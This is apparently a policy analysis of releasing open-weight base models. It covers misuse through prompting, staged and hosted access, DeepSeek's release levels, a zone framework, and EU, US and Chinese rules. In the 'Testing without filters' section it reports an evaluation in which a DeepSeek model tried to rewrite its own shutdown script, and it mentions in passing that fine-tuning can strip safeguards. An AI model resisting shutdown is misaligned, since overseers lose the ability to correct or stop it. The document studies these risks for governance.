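An open download does nothing to prevent in-context misuse, because whoever runs the weights also chooses the prompt. The developer can attach a licence, but licences seldom deal with misuse in any detail. The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* mainly sets commercial terms. A company that sells access to language models and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement before using Kimi K3 commercially. Users must also obey the law, but the licence contains no list of prohibited uses. Such a list would not stop someone intent on fraud, but it could give a hosting site a reason to take down a harmful variant. However, Tse and colleagues note that people who modify a model and upload it again do not reliably keep its use restrictions.

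A developer that approves each user individually can keep out most of the unskilled people whose easiest way to misuse a model is to prompt it with harmful examples. A form that anyone can accept, like the one for Apertus, does not keep them out.

When a developer gives weights only to approved applicants, any one of them can make the weights public. In February 2023, Meta offered its original LLaMA, a base model, to researchers who applied. Within about two weeks, someone had posted the weights online, where people could download them without applying or after Meta had turned them down.

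The risk of a leak grows with the number of users. If each of n users independently has a probability p of leaking the weights in a given year, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.1%, a value invented for illustration, the probability of a leak is about 2% for 20 users and 39% for 500. Approval can therefore work for a small group of testers, but it is a poor way to serve a whole research field for years. A developer could give each user a copy with a different hidden mark, which might deter leaks by making them traceable. Tse and colleagues say that people can defeat such marks with some effort.

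### Hosted access

A developer that hosts a base model can read prompts, block some of them and close accounts. In-context misuse is fairly easy to monitor this way because the user has to send the harmful question to the developer's servers.

A filter that looks only for harmful examples would miss a lot of misuse, because base models can also follow instructions after harmless examples, as with URIAL, and sometimes comply with harmful requests without any examples. The filter therefore also has to check the new question and the model's output. If the filter misses a harmful request, a hosted assistant may still refuse it, but a base model probably won't. A hosted base model therefore needs a stricter filter, which blocks more legitimate work.

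Hosting also gives less protection if customers can fine-tune the model on the developer's servers, because fine-tuning can override a hosted model's safeguards, according to Tse and colleagues. Even so, hosting is a practical way to let a few researchers study a base model that is too risky to publish. For example, Zhao and colleagues tested the base version of GPT-4, although OpenAI never released its weights.

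### Staged release and GLM-5.3

Developers can release a model through several channels in turn. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in the summer of 2026, citing the risk that people would use the model for harm as well as for defence. According to Tse and colleagues, whose framework Z.AI co-wrote, vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and offered the model through its servers. It published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations and other preparations. Ding and Anderson report that Z.AI also warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before publishing the weights.

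This order makes sense for hacking, because an organisation that learns of a flaw in time can repair it before attackers have the model. Much of the misuse that Wang and colleagues studied has no equivalent repair. Two weeks' notice does not make people much harder to defraud, and it is too short for most improvements in defences against biological weapons. A delay could still help if early testers found something that made the developer change the model or cancel the release, but otherwise the protection ends when the weights go online.

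A gap between announcing a model and releasing its weights is not evidence of a safety review. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, according to hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026). The wait resembles Z.AI's two-week delay, but hfviewer mentions no safety reason for it.

### Publishing only the assistant, or nothing

If a developer publishes only the assistant version of a model, attackers can usually remove its refusals, and they may also be able to get something close to the base model. In August 2025, the researcher Jack Morris fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on ordinary web text until it continued text much as a base model would, and published the result. This did not recover the original weights, so researchers can't use the copy as a clean record of the model before post-training. Attackers don't need one, so withholding the base version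 probably inconveniences researchers more than attackers.

Of these options, only withholding every version prevents people from running the model privately, provided that nobody steals the weights. Alibaba did this with its latest flagship Qwen model. Ding and Anderson link the decision to China's proposed export rules but quote no explanation from Alibaba. A commercial motive would explain it equally well, since anyone who wants the model has to get it through Alibaba. Withholding the model also leaves other companies' published models and Alibaba's earlier Qwen models available.

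### Which developers publish base versions

Most of the well-known open-weight families below include a base version. gpt-oss and Kimi K3 are the main exceptions.

| Family | Developer | Released | Base version published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Google | March 2025 | Yes |
| Qwen3 | Alibaba | April 2025 | For smaller models, but not for the largest as of July 2025 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | Yes |
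| GLM-4.5 | Z.AI | July 2025 | Yes |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | August 2025 | No |
| OLMo 3 | Allen Institute for AI | November 2025 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 preview | DeepSeek | April 2026 | Yes, in both sizes |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | July 2026 | None listed |
| Apertus 1.5 | ETH Zurich, EPFL and partners | 2026 | Yes |

Moonshot AI changed its practice within a year. It offered the base version of Kimi K2 on a separate page, *Kimi K2 Base*. The Kimi K3 model card, which a user has copied to Hugging Face, announces the release of the "full Kimi K3 model weights" but lists no base version and doesn't explain the omission.

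Moonshot AI had run into the same problem when it compared Kimi K2's base version with other models. It said it used the older Qwen2.5-72B because Alibaba had not published the base version of its largest Qwen3 model.

No developer in the table appears to have publicly given in-context misuse as its reason for not releasing a base version. Commercial reasons are plausible, because a strong base model is a good starting point for a rival's product. A developer may also want to support fewer versions. Unless the developer explains its decision, a missing base version is not evidence that it considered that version dangerous.

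### What the DeepSeek V4 base models can do

The strongest base models in the table are much more capable than the ones Wang and colleagues tested in 2024. Two of them are DeepSeek's V4-Flash-Base, with 284 billion parameters, and V4-Pro-Base, with 1.6 trillion. DeepSeek offers both under the permissive MIT licence, according to its model card. NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* (2026) dates the larger model's release to 24 April 2026.

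DeepSeek measured most of its base models' abilities by putting worked examples in the prompt, the technique that in-context misuse relies on. On SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual questions, V4-Pro-Base scored 55.2% with 25 examples, and the base version of the previous model, V3.2, scored 28.3%. DeepSeek's finished assistant, V4-Pro, scored 45.0% without extended reasoning and 57.9% at its highest reasoning setting. The comparison is rough because the base model and the assistant may have been scored differently, but it suggests that a prompted base model can recall facts about as well as the assistant.

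The base model did less well on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam that often requires reasoning. It scored 73.5% with five examples, while the assistant scored between 82.9% and 87.5%, depending on the reasoning setting. Both tests use harmless questions. The results suggest that examples in a prompt can bring out most of what a modern base model knows, but not all of the problem-solving ability that post-training adds.

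Hardware still limits casual misuse. DeepSeek stores most of the base models' parameters in one byte each, so the files are roughly 1,600 gigabytes for V4-Pro-Base and 284 gigabytes for V4-Flash-Base. Neither fits in the memory of an ordinary home computer, so an unskilled user would have to rent suitable machines or find a company that hosts the base version, and that company could filter the prompts.

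### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek published the V4 base models before it had a public policy on when to release weights. In 2025, the South China Morning Post article *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that the company tested its models internally for severe risks, and that Chinese companies did not announce the results of such tests. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risks.

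DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. For each risk, the company compares a new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed models. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describe the resulting levels.

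| Level | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, measures to reduce the risk, a test without service filters, consideration of a staged release, and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
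| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and approval by the ethics committee |

A red line is an outcome that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the gap between that line and the risk remaining after precautions. DeepSeek rates each kind of risk separately because a model with mediocre average scores could still be the best available at hacking. Approval to host a model does not cover publishing its weights. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, switch to another version of the model, or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

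L1 is a form of the marginal-risk test, but it compares only what models can do, not what they cost to run. A model slightly weaker than the strongest open one would count as L1 even if it ran on a home computer and the stronger one needed a data centre. Ordinary users who might rely on in-context misuse would then have a much better tool than before.

The comparison also changes as open models improve. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) mentions red-line analysis only for L2 and L3. If another developer published a model that crossed a red line, DeepSeek could rate a slightly weaker model L1 and publish it without that analysis. DeepSeek plans to record each model's cumulative and marginal contributions to risk, which could reveal the problem, but its levels do not depend on that record.

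### Testing without filters

The best part of the policy for open weights is the test without service filters, because the filters do not come with the download. In Concordia AI's recent evaluation of a DeepSeek model, the model tried to rewrite a script for shutting it down in 12% of cases with the filters on and 40% with them off, ChinaTechNews reports. Testing only the hosted service would have missed most of this behaviour.

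Accounts of the policy differ on which models require the test. 程 lists it as a condition for L2, while *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek will run it on every model it intends to publish. The difference matters mainly for L1 models, the least restricted group.

Switching off the filters leaves the model's trained refusals in place. Press accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention removing those refusals or fine-tuning the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If DeepSeek does neither, its test measures what a user could do with the unchanged weights and understates what a more skilled user could do.

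### How the levels would apply to a base version

The press accounts don't mention base versions either, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek would rate one separately from its assistant. A separate rating could easily be too low, because a base model might count as L1 before post-training and L2 or L3 afterwards. The 14-point gap on MMLU-Pro between V4-Pro-Base and the assistant at its highest setting suggests how misleading the base model's own scores could be. DeepSeek could avoid this by rating a base version at least as high as the best assistant it has built from that version.

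Two of DeepSeek's other commitments would help with base versions. 程 reports that L2 models should preferably have safeguards that keep working after release. Filtering the pretraining data is a good candidate, and it would protect the base version too. DeepSeek also promises a model card with every general-purpose release. The card will describe the pretraining data, summarise the test results and explain the decision to publish. It would be the obvious place to justify releasing a base version under this policy.

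### The green, yellow and red zones

Tse and colleagues' framework sorts models into zones by the risk that remains after precautions. It applies only to models whose abilities in dangerous areas approach or match those of frontier models, so it excludes most small research models.

- In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights with basic precautions such as documentation and monitoring of reports from users.
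- In the yellow zone, it should restrict access, for example by hosting the model, admitting vetted researchers or releasing in stages.
- In the red zone, it should suspend the release until it has evaluated the model again.

A model can also move into the red zone after its weights are public. The developer can't withdraw them, so hosting sites and potential victims have to respond instead.

Tse and colleagues set the boundaries by considering where and how people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses a threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. They recommend judging these considerations as a whole and offer no formula.

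They do conclude that thresholds should be lower for open weights. Concordia's shutdown test can illustrate why. Suppose a developer would accept the dangerous behaviour in at most 20% of cases, an invented limit. It could host the DeepSeek model, which showed the behaviour in 12% of cases with filters, but could not publish the weights, because the same model showed it in 40% of cases without filters. The same logic applies to misuse.

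Tse and colleagues would also judge an open model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do after fine-tuning. They use "base model" for whatever original model a developer releases, and have no separate rule for models that have only been pretrained. Their approach still gives a sensible answer for these models. A pretrained model and the assistant built from it should usually fall in the same or neighbouring zones, because a well-resourced group could turn one into something like the other. DeepSeek's comparison would give a similar result only if the company took later post-training into account.

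The yellow zone is harder to apply to a staged release that ends in an open download. If a model is tolerable only while access is restricted, lifting the restriction makes it intolerable unless something has changed. For example, defenders may have repaired their systems, or new tests may have shown that the risk is lower than the developer feared. Tse and colleagues use GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, but they don't say which zone it was in or what had changed by the time Z.AI published the weights. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the stages reduced the risk or only postponed it.

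### Whether these conditions are a norm yet

The Chinese companies behind the strongest open models now treat at least some models differently from others, whatever their reasons, and there are some signs that this is becoming a norm. DeepSeek has written down its conditions for release, Z.AI has helped write a framework and released a model in stages, and Moonshot has filtered hacking material out of training data. Alibaba withheld its flagship, though news that it had openly released the smaller Qwen4-35B-A3B appeared on the same day as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

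Part of the agreement comes from a common source, Concordia AI. It wrote the zone framework with Z.AI and helped write an earlier framework, from which DeepSeek took categories for its red lines. DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia's evaluation of its model. A sentence about choosing the right channel in DeepSeek's policy, quoted in Exame (2026), closely matches one in Tse and colleagues' framework. Agreement between two companies that have worked with the same adviser is weaker evidence of a general norm than agreement they reached independently.

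Tse and colleagues write that there is no consensus on how to manage the risks of open weights. Published testing is also rare. *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news article, cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies, or about 31 models. The figure probably makes practice look worse than it is, because the 857 must include many small or closely related models that hardly need their own tests.

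The conditions are also new. DeepSeek's policy was two days old on 5 December 2026, and Exame notes that the policy did not close any particular model. Nobody can yet know whether DeepSeek would hold back an L3 model that its competitors were about to match. 刘 doubts more generally that companies will keep voluntary safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests.

Enforcement depends on the developers. DeepSeek's ethics committee must have at least seven members, drawn from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the people who evaluate models must be independent of those who manage releases, which is a useful protection. But the committee gives final approval, and it can include staff from the model and product teams, who have an interest in seeing their work published.

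Outsiders will struggle to check the committee's decisions. DeepSeek's red lines depend on expert judgment instead of numerical limits, and the company has not promised to publish its full analysis of the safety margin for an L3 model. An internal record could help a regulator or auditor with the power to demand it. Everyone else will rely mainly on the model card, and its value will depend on how much detail DeepSeek includes.

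Developers don't yet have a common practice for releasing base versions. Moonshot published one for Kimi K2 but listed none for that model's stronger successor, while DeepSeek published one for a model it called the best open model available. Neither company publicly justified its choice with an argument about in-context misuse. Developers are beginning to accept that they should justify publishing the weights of a very capable model, but so far nobody seems to expect a separate justification for the base version.

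## Government rules and the public dispute over open weights

DeepSeek's release policy and the framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI are voluntary, and as of early December 2026 no rule in force in the European Union, the United States or China requires safeguards specifically for base models. EU law comes closest because it requires developers of the most powerful models to reduce serious risks, whether or not they have done any post-training.

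| Jurisdiction | Main rules in force | Must a base model have safeguards? | Do the rules separate it from an assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | AI Act | Only if it poses "systemic risk", and the developer chooses the safeguards | No, both count as stages of one model |
| United States, federal | No general safety law for open models | No | No |
| California | SB 53 | No, but large developers must publish how they manage risk | Not by name, though post-training counts towards the size threshold |
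| China | Rules for public AI services, and temporary export registration | Apparently not, if the developer only publishes weights | Only indirectly, because the safety rules apply to services |

### The EU treats both versions as one model

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A large base model therefore counts, even if it isn't good at following instructions.

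Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based, has to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers who release the weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the first two requirements. The Commission doesn't accept licences that require some users to buy separate commercial rights, so Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify, while the MIT licence on DeepSeek's V4 base models should.

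None of those duties concerns harmful answers. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the law presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity. The exemption for open-source developers does not cover these models.

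A common estimate of training compute is C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model, trained on about 17 trillion tokens, this gives roughly 7 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the Chinese models with the most training compute used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, above the threshold.

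The law leaves the choice of safeguards to the developer. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, whose examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse and staging access. Developers who sign the code agree that their safeguards should withstand attacks such as fine-tuning, taking into account how they release the model. For open weights, refusal training alone would be hard to defend under that standard, since a short round of fine-tuning usually undoes it.

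Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main pretraining run and includes any later training by the same developer. A developer therefore can't avoid the systemic-risk duties by publishing a base version and calling it unfinished. It also has to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the threshold, and it may learn this before post-training begins.

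People who modify someone else's model become responsible as its provider only if they change it substantially. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For Apertus 70B, that would mean training on nearly 6 trillion more tokens. Under this test, companies that adapt a model to their own documents are exempt, but so are people who strip out safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used to pretrain the models. Someone who did the same to a much larger model and uploaded the result would fall far below the threshold.

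Wright (2026) reports in *AI Round-Up* that the Commission's powers to enforce these duties took effect on 2 August 2026, and that its AI Office sent leading AI companies formal requests about their security practices on 24 August. No public case appears to have tested what safeguards a base model needs when its developer publishes it.

### American rules on disclosure and origin

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 included a definition that suited base models well. It covered powerful models that people could easily modify to perform dangerous tasks, even if the released version had safeguards. A model that was clumsy to use or refused harmful requests could therefore still have been covered. The order also asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, to study open weights. In July 2024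 the NTIA concluded that there was too little evidence to justify restricting them or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Export law has not filled the gap in rules on open weights. A rule from the last days of the Biden administration would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published ones, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. The government has since used export law to restrict hosted models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department told Anthropic on 12 June 2026 that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched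 both models off worldwide, which no developer could have done with weights that people had already downloaded.

US federal policy on AI safety relies on voluntary commitments. ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026) reports that in autumn 2026 Trump and leading AI companies signed an accord on internal risk controls and outside audits. Trump rejected new federal rules and called the accord "morally binding".

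California's SB 53 law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a report on each new model when they release it. Giving outsiders a model to use, copy or modify counts as release, so publishing a base model's weights would count. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

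SB 53 does not mention base models, but its threshold of 10²⁶ operations could still treat them differently from assistants, because the total includes any fine-tuning and reinforcement learning the developer has done. A base model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would be exempt, while an assistant the developer made from it with another 2 × 10²⁵ would not. Someone else could download the exempt model and do that extra training. By Epoch AI's estimates, no Chinese model released by October 2026 used enough compute to be covered.

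Concern in Congress is mainly about where models come from. The Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, spent seven months investigating American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation concerned the national, economic and cyber security implications of building these models into American products, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). On 20 November the chairmen published 12 nonbinding recommendations. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from government systems and federal contract work and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

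Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* adds that the chairmen proposed a national open-weight initiative with public computing power and shared evaluation facilities. Such facilities could help universities that can't afford to test a base model properly.

A rule based on origin is hard to apply to models that others have trained further. The coding company Cursor built its model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Press accounts don't explain whether the proposed ban would treat Composer 2 as Chinese or American, or how much retraining would change the answer. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, also finds the chairmen's account of the security risks vague. They warned of dangers that ordinary evaluations might miss, but Uren thinks any AI system could have such dangers.

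### China's rules in force and its drafts

China's main safety rules for language models, the interim measures of 2023, require companies that offer generative AI services to the public in China to register and assess those services. Lianhe Zaobao's *中国公安部网安局：逾六成受检企业AI训练数据存在合规问题* reports that the police's cybersecurity bureau reminded companies building on somebody else's registered model that they must do this too. The measures' main requirement for pretraining data is that it come from lawful sources. But the measures exempt developers who don't offer a service to the public in China, so publishing a base model's weights does not seem to trigger them by itself.

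On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. According to National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026), public comments were due by 15 November, but exporters have had to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day of the announcement. The bans and licences are still a draft.

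The draft would require a licence to export the core technology of a leading model. ChinaTalk reports that a model would count as leading if it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or use. Since mid-2024, only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, have passed 2 trillion parameters.

The draft covers "key checkpoints" as well as finished weights. A base model is the checkpoint from which a developer makes its assistant, so this wording probably covers base models, though the draft does not require them to have safeguards. Some technologies would be banned outright. Colville explains in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* that these include AI that is highly successful at producing and running malicious code. A base model that can't yet operate tools might stay under a limit on hacking ability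 that its post-trained version would exceed.

The effect on open releases could still be small. The commerce ministry plans to license open-source releases automatically, with approval almost as soon as a company applies, according to its explanation in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. The article also cites a state-media report that DeepSeek and MiniMax registered after the announcement and went ahead with open releases. Models that are already public would be exempt, which, as ChinaTalk points out, gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule becomes final. That incentive is bad for safety because hurried releases leave less time for testing.

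China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, takes a broader view of risk in version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, published on 14 September 2026. OhmyNews' *자기 진화하는 AI, 인류의 위협인가 공공재인가* describes new sections on AI agents and autonomous cyberattacks, and more attention to the security of open-source models and supply chains. The framework is non-binding technical guidance with no compliance deadline, but regulators refer to it when companies register AI services, so it may influence what regulators demand. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, had already found growing concern about the abuse of open-source models in version 2.0, and suggested that the framework could preview later standards or regulations. Published accounts of version 3.0 mention no separate safeguards for base models.

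### The July letter and Anthropic's reply

The dispute over new rules became much more public on 24 July 2026, when technology companies published a letter asking the US government not to ban open weights. The letter had 25 signatories at first, more than 70 within days and more than 270 by 3 August.

They want startups, universities and public bodies to be able to build on strong models without training their own or paying the highest prices. They argue that competition would lower costs and spread the benefits, and that customers who run a model themselves can keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They also see a safety risk in a few companies controlling all the advanced models, because each becomes a single point of failure whose flaws outsiders may not see. They asked the government to fund computing power and shared evaluation tools, and to base protections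 on "real and demonstrated harms".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a few days later in a post on the company's website. He denied ever seeking a ban on open weights and agreed with much of the letter's argument about access and competition. He wrote that banning American companies from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American companies. He supports three other measures: keeping powerful chips from China, stopping large-scale distillation (training a model on another's outputs), and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt from the tests.

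Amodei's doubts about openness are strongest in biology, where an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defenders would need years to produce and distribute a response. Amodei thinks tests before release should settle such questions.

The two sides differ most over whether to wait for demonstrated harm or test models first. Waiting makes sense for a hosted model, but much less for weights that nobody can recall. Testing first is therefore the better rule for very capable open models, even though tests can miss dangers. Neither the signatories nor Amodei discussed base models separately, and a testing law would have to cover what post-training could add to them.

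### Who has a commercial stake

Many of the signatories would gain from wider use of open models. Nvidia sells the chips that run them, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computing power, and Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models for paying customers. DoorDash, which uses Chinese models, and SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, also signed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* notes that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). They lose some business to open models but also publish some of their own.

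Anthropic sells closed models, and cheaper open ones compete with them. Amodei acknowledges that banning Chinese models would protect American AI companies but denies that this was ever the aim. The measures Amodei does support could also help Anthropic commercially. Limits on chips and distillation would slow Chinese rivals, and mandatory testing would burden a new competitor more than a company that already tests its models.

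These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't make the claims false. Some signatories have much less to gain, such as EleutherAI, the nonprofit behind the Pythia base models.

### Tiered release, competition and decentralised power

Several researchers want shared standards for how open a model can be. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that release decisions now depend entirely on each developer's judgment. They call for clear thresholds for open release, along with better technical safeguards and a society better prepared for misuse. They see this as a way to preserve openness, because one serious incident could turn the public against open models.

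A similar idea has appeared in Chinese state media. Yuyuan Tantian's *全球下載量破百億 中國AI大模型開源力破西方偏見* quotes AI policy researchers who would open basic abilities to everyone, limit access to some frontier abilities, and require access controls and safety tests for high-risk ones. The article argues for judging models by what they can do instead of which country they come from. That principle would benefit Chinese developers, but a model's abilities are also a better guide to its risk of misuse than its country of origin.

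Kapoor and colleagues, who proposed the marginal-risk test, put more weight on competition and access. They argued that open models make markets less concentrated and let more people decide how AI should behave. This argument is particularly strong for base models, because groups that build on them can choose an assistant's values.

How widely open weights spread power depends on the hardware needed to run them. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that the most capable open models can need equipment worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. These models give more independence to governments, companies and well-funded universities than to individuals. Smaller base models spread control more widely, and tiered release would leave most of them unrestricted because they are less capable.

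The two camps' positions are therefore compatible for most models. They conflict over the few base models that are more capable than any already open, because wide access to these would be most valuable and mistakes would be hardest to repair.

### Whether national rules only move users abroad

Opponents of restrictions often argue that if one country limits its own open models, users will choose foreign ones. Hedlin makes this argument about the United States and suggests that the government promise tens of billions of dollars to buy safe, capable open models from American developers.

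Users can clearly switch models. Uren reports that in August 2026, 60% of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. That figure would not include companies' private use of downloaded models. American hosted models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face derived from Alibaba's Qwen family.

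But these users switched for low prices and flexibility, without any American law restricting open models. The figures therefore show how easily people could replace a missing American model, but give little evidence of how they would react to a safeguard they barely notice. A company that automates customer support would have no reason to change models if the developer filtered out hazardous virology, but it would if the government banned the model or a safeguard made it much worse, as the tamper-resistant method TAR did.

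An attacker who wants the filtered-out virology knowledge would switch to a comparable foreign model if one still had it. This limits how much one country's filtering can achieve, but the substitution argument is still a weak objection to filtering, because filtering has little downside for ordinary users. The argument is also weak when a country's best model is well ahead of foreign ones, because withholding that model gives defenders time until the others catch up.

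The argument also depends on foreign governments continuing to allow open releases. Webster concludes that Beijing has so far considered the risks acceptable but could stop releases if the risks came to outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. Proof that a model could help create a dangerous pathogen might change officials' minds, although they could respond by requiring safeguards instead of closing the models. China's export draft shows that the government is already building the legal means to intervene.

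### What a single defector can undo

Supporters of binding rules similarly argue that voluntary restraint fails if even one developer publishes what the others hold back. Özcan and colleagues point out that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for extra testing, and that within weeks DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. This is good evidence that rivals don't have to follow one company's example, but weaker evidence that their releases were dangerous, since OpenAI published its model too and the Chinese models might have passed the same tests.

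How much one defector can undo depends on how good its model is. If cᵢ is the dangerous ability of developer i's best model, attackers can download

A = max {cᵢ : developer i publishes}.

Suppose three developers have models that score 100, 90 and 60. If only the leader withholds its weights, attackers can get the model that scores 90. If the top two withhold theirs, attackers can get only the one that scores 60. If the second developer later releases its weights, attackers can get 90 again, but the leader's restraint still keeps the last 10 points out of reach. If the second model scored 99, that restraint would deny attackers only one point.

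Leading open models often perform similarly, as Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash did on Moonshot's hacking test. A developer that defects can also loosen policies like DeepSeek's, which compare each new model with the strongest open one.

Restraint can still be worthwhile if it lasts long enough for defenders to act, which is likelier for hacking than for biology.

Defection is also a problem for national laws. A country that requires safeguards can bind its own developers, but attackers elsewhere can use whatever models are allowed by the least strict country able to build them. Amodei accepts this and writes that mandatory testing would have to include China to be effective. There has been little progress towards that. The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* reports that on 23 July 2026 the United States, China and 19 other Asia-Pacific economies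 endorsed open-source AI with "strong security assurance", but the phrase does not specify a test or threshold.

An agreement would need to cover only the few companies able to publish a model more capable than the rest, because small and mid-range base models add little to what attackers already have. Most of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Webster has no doubt that the Chinese government could stop their release.
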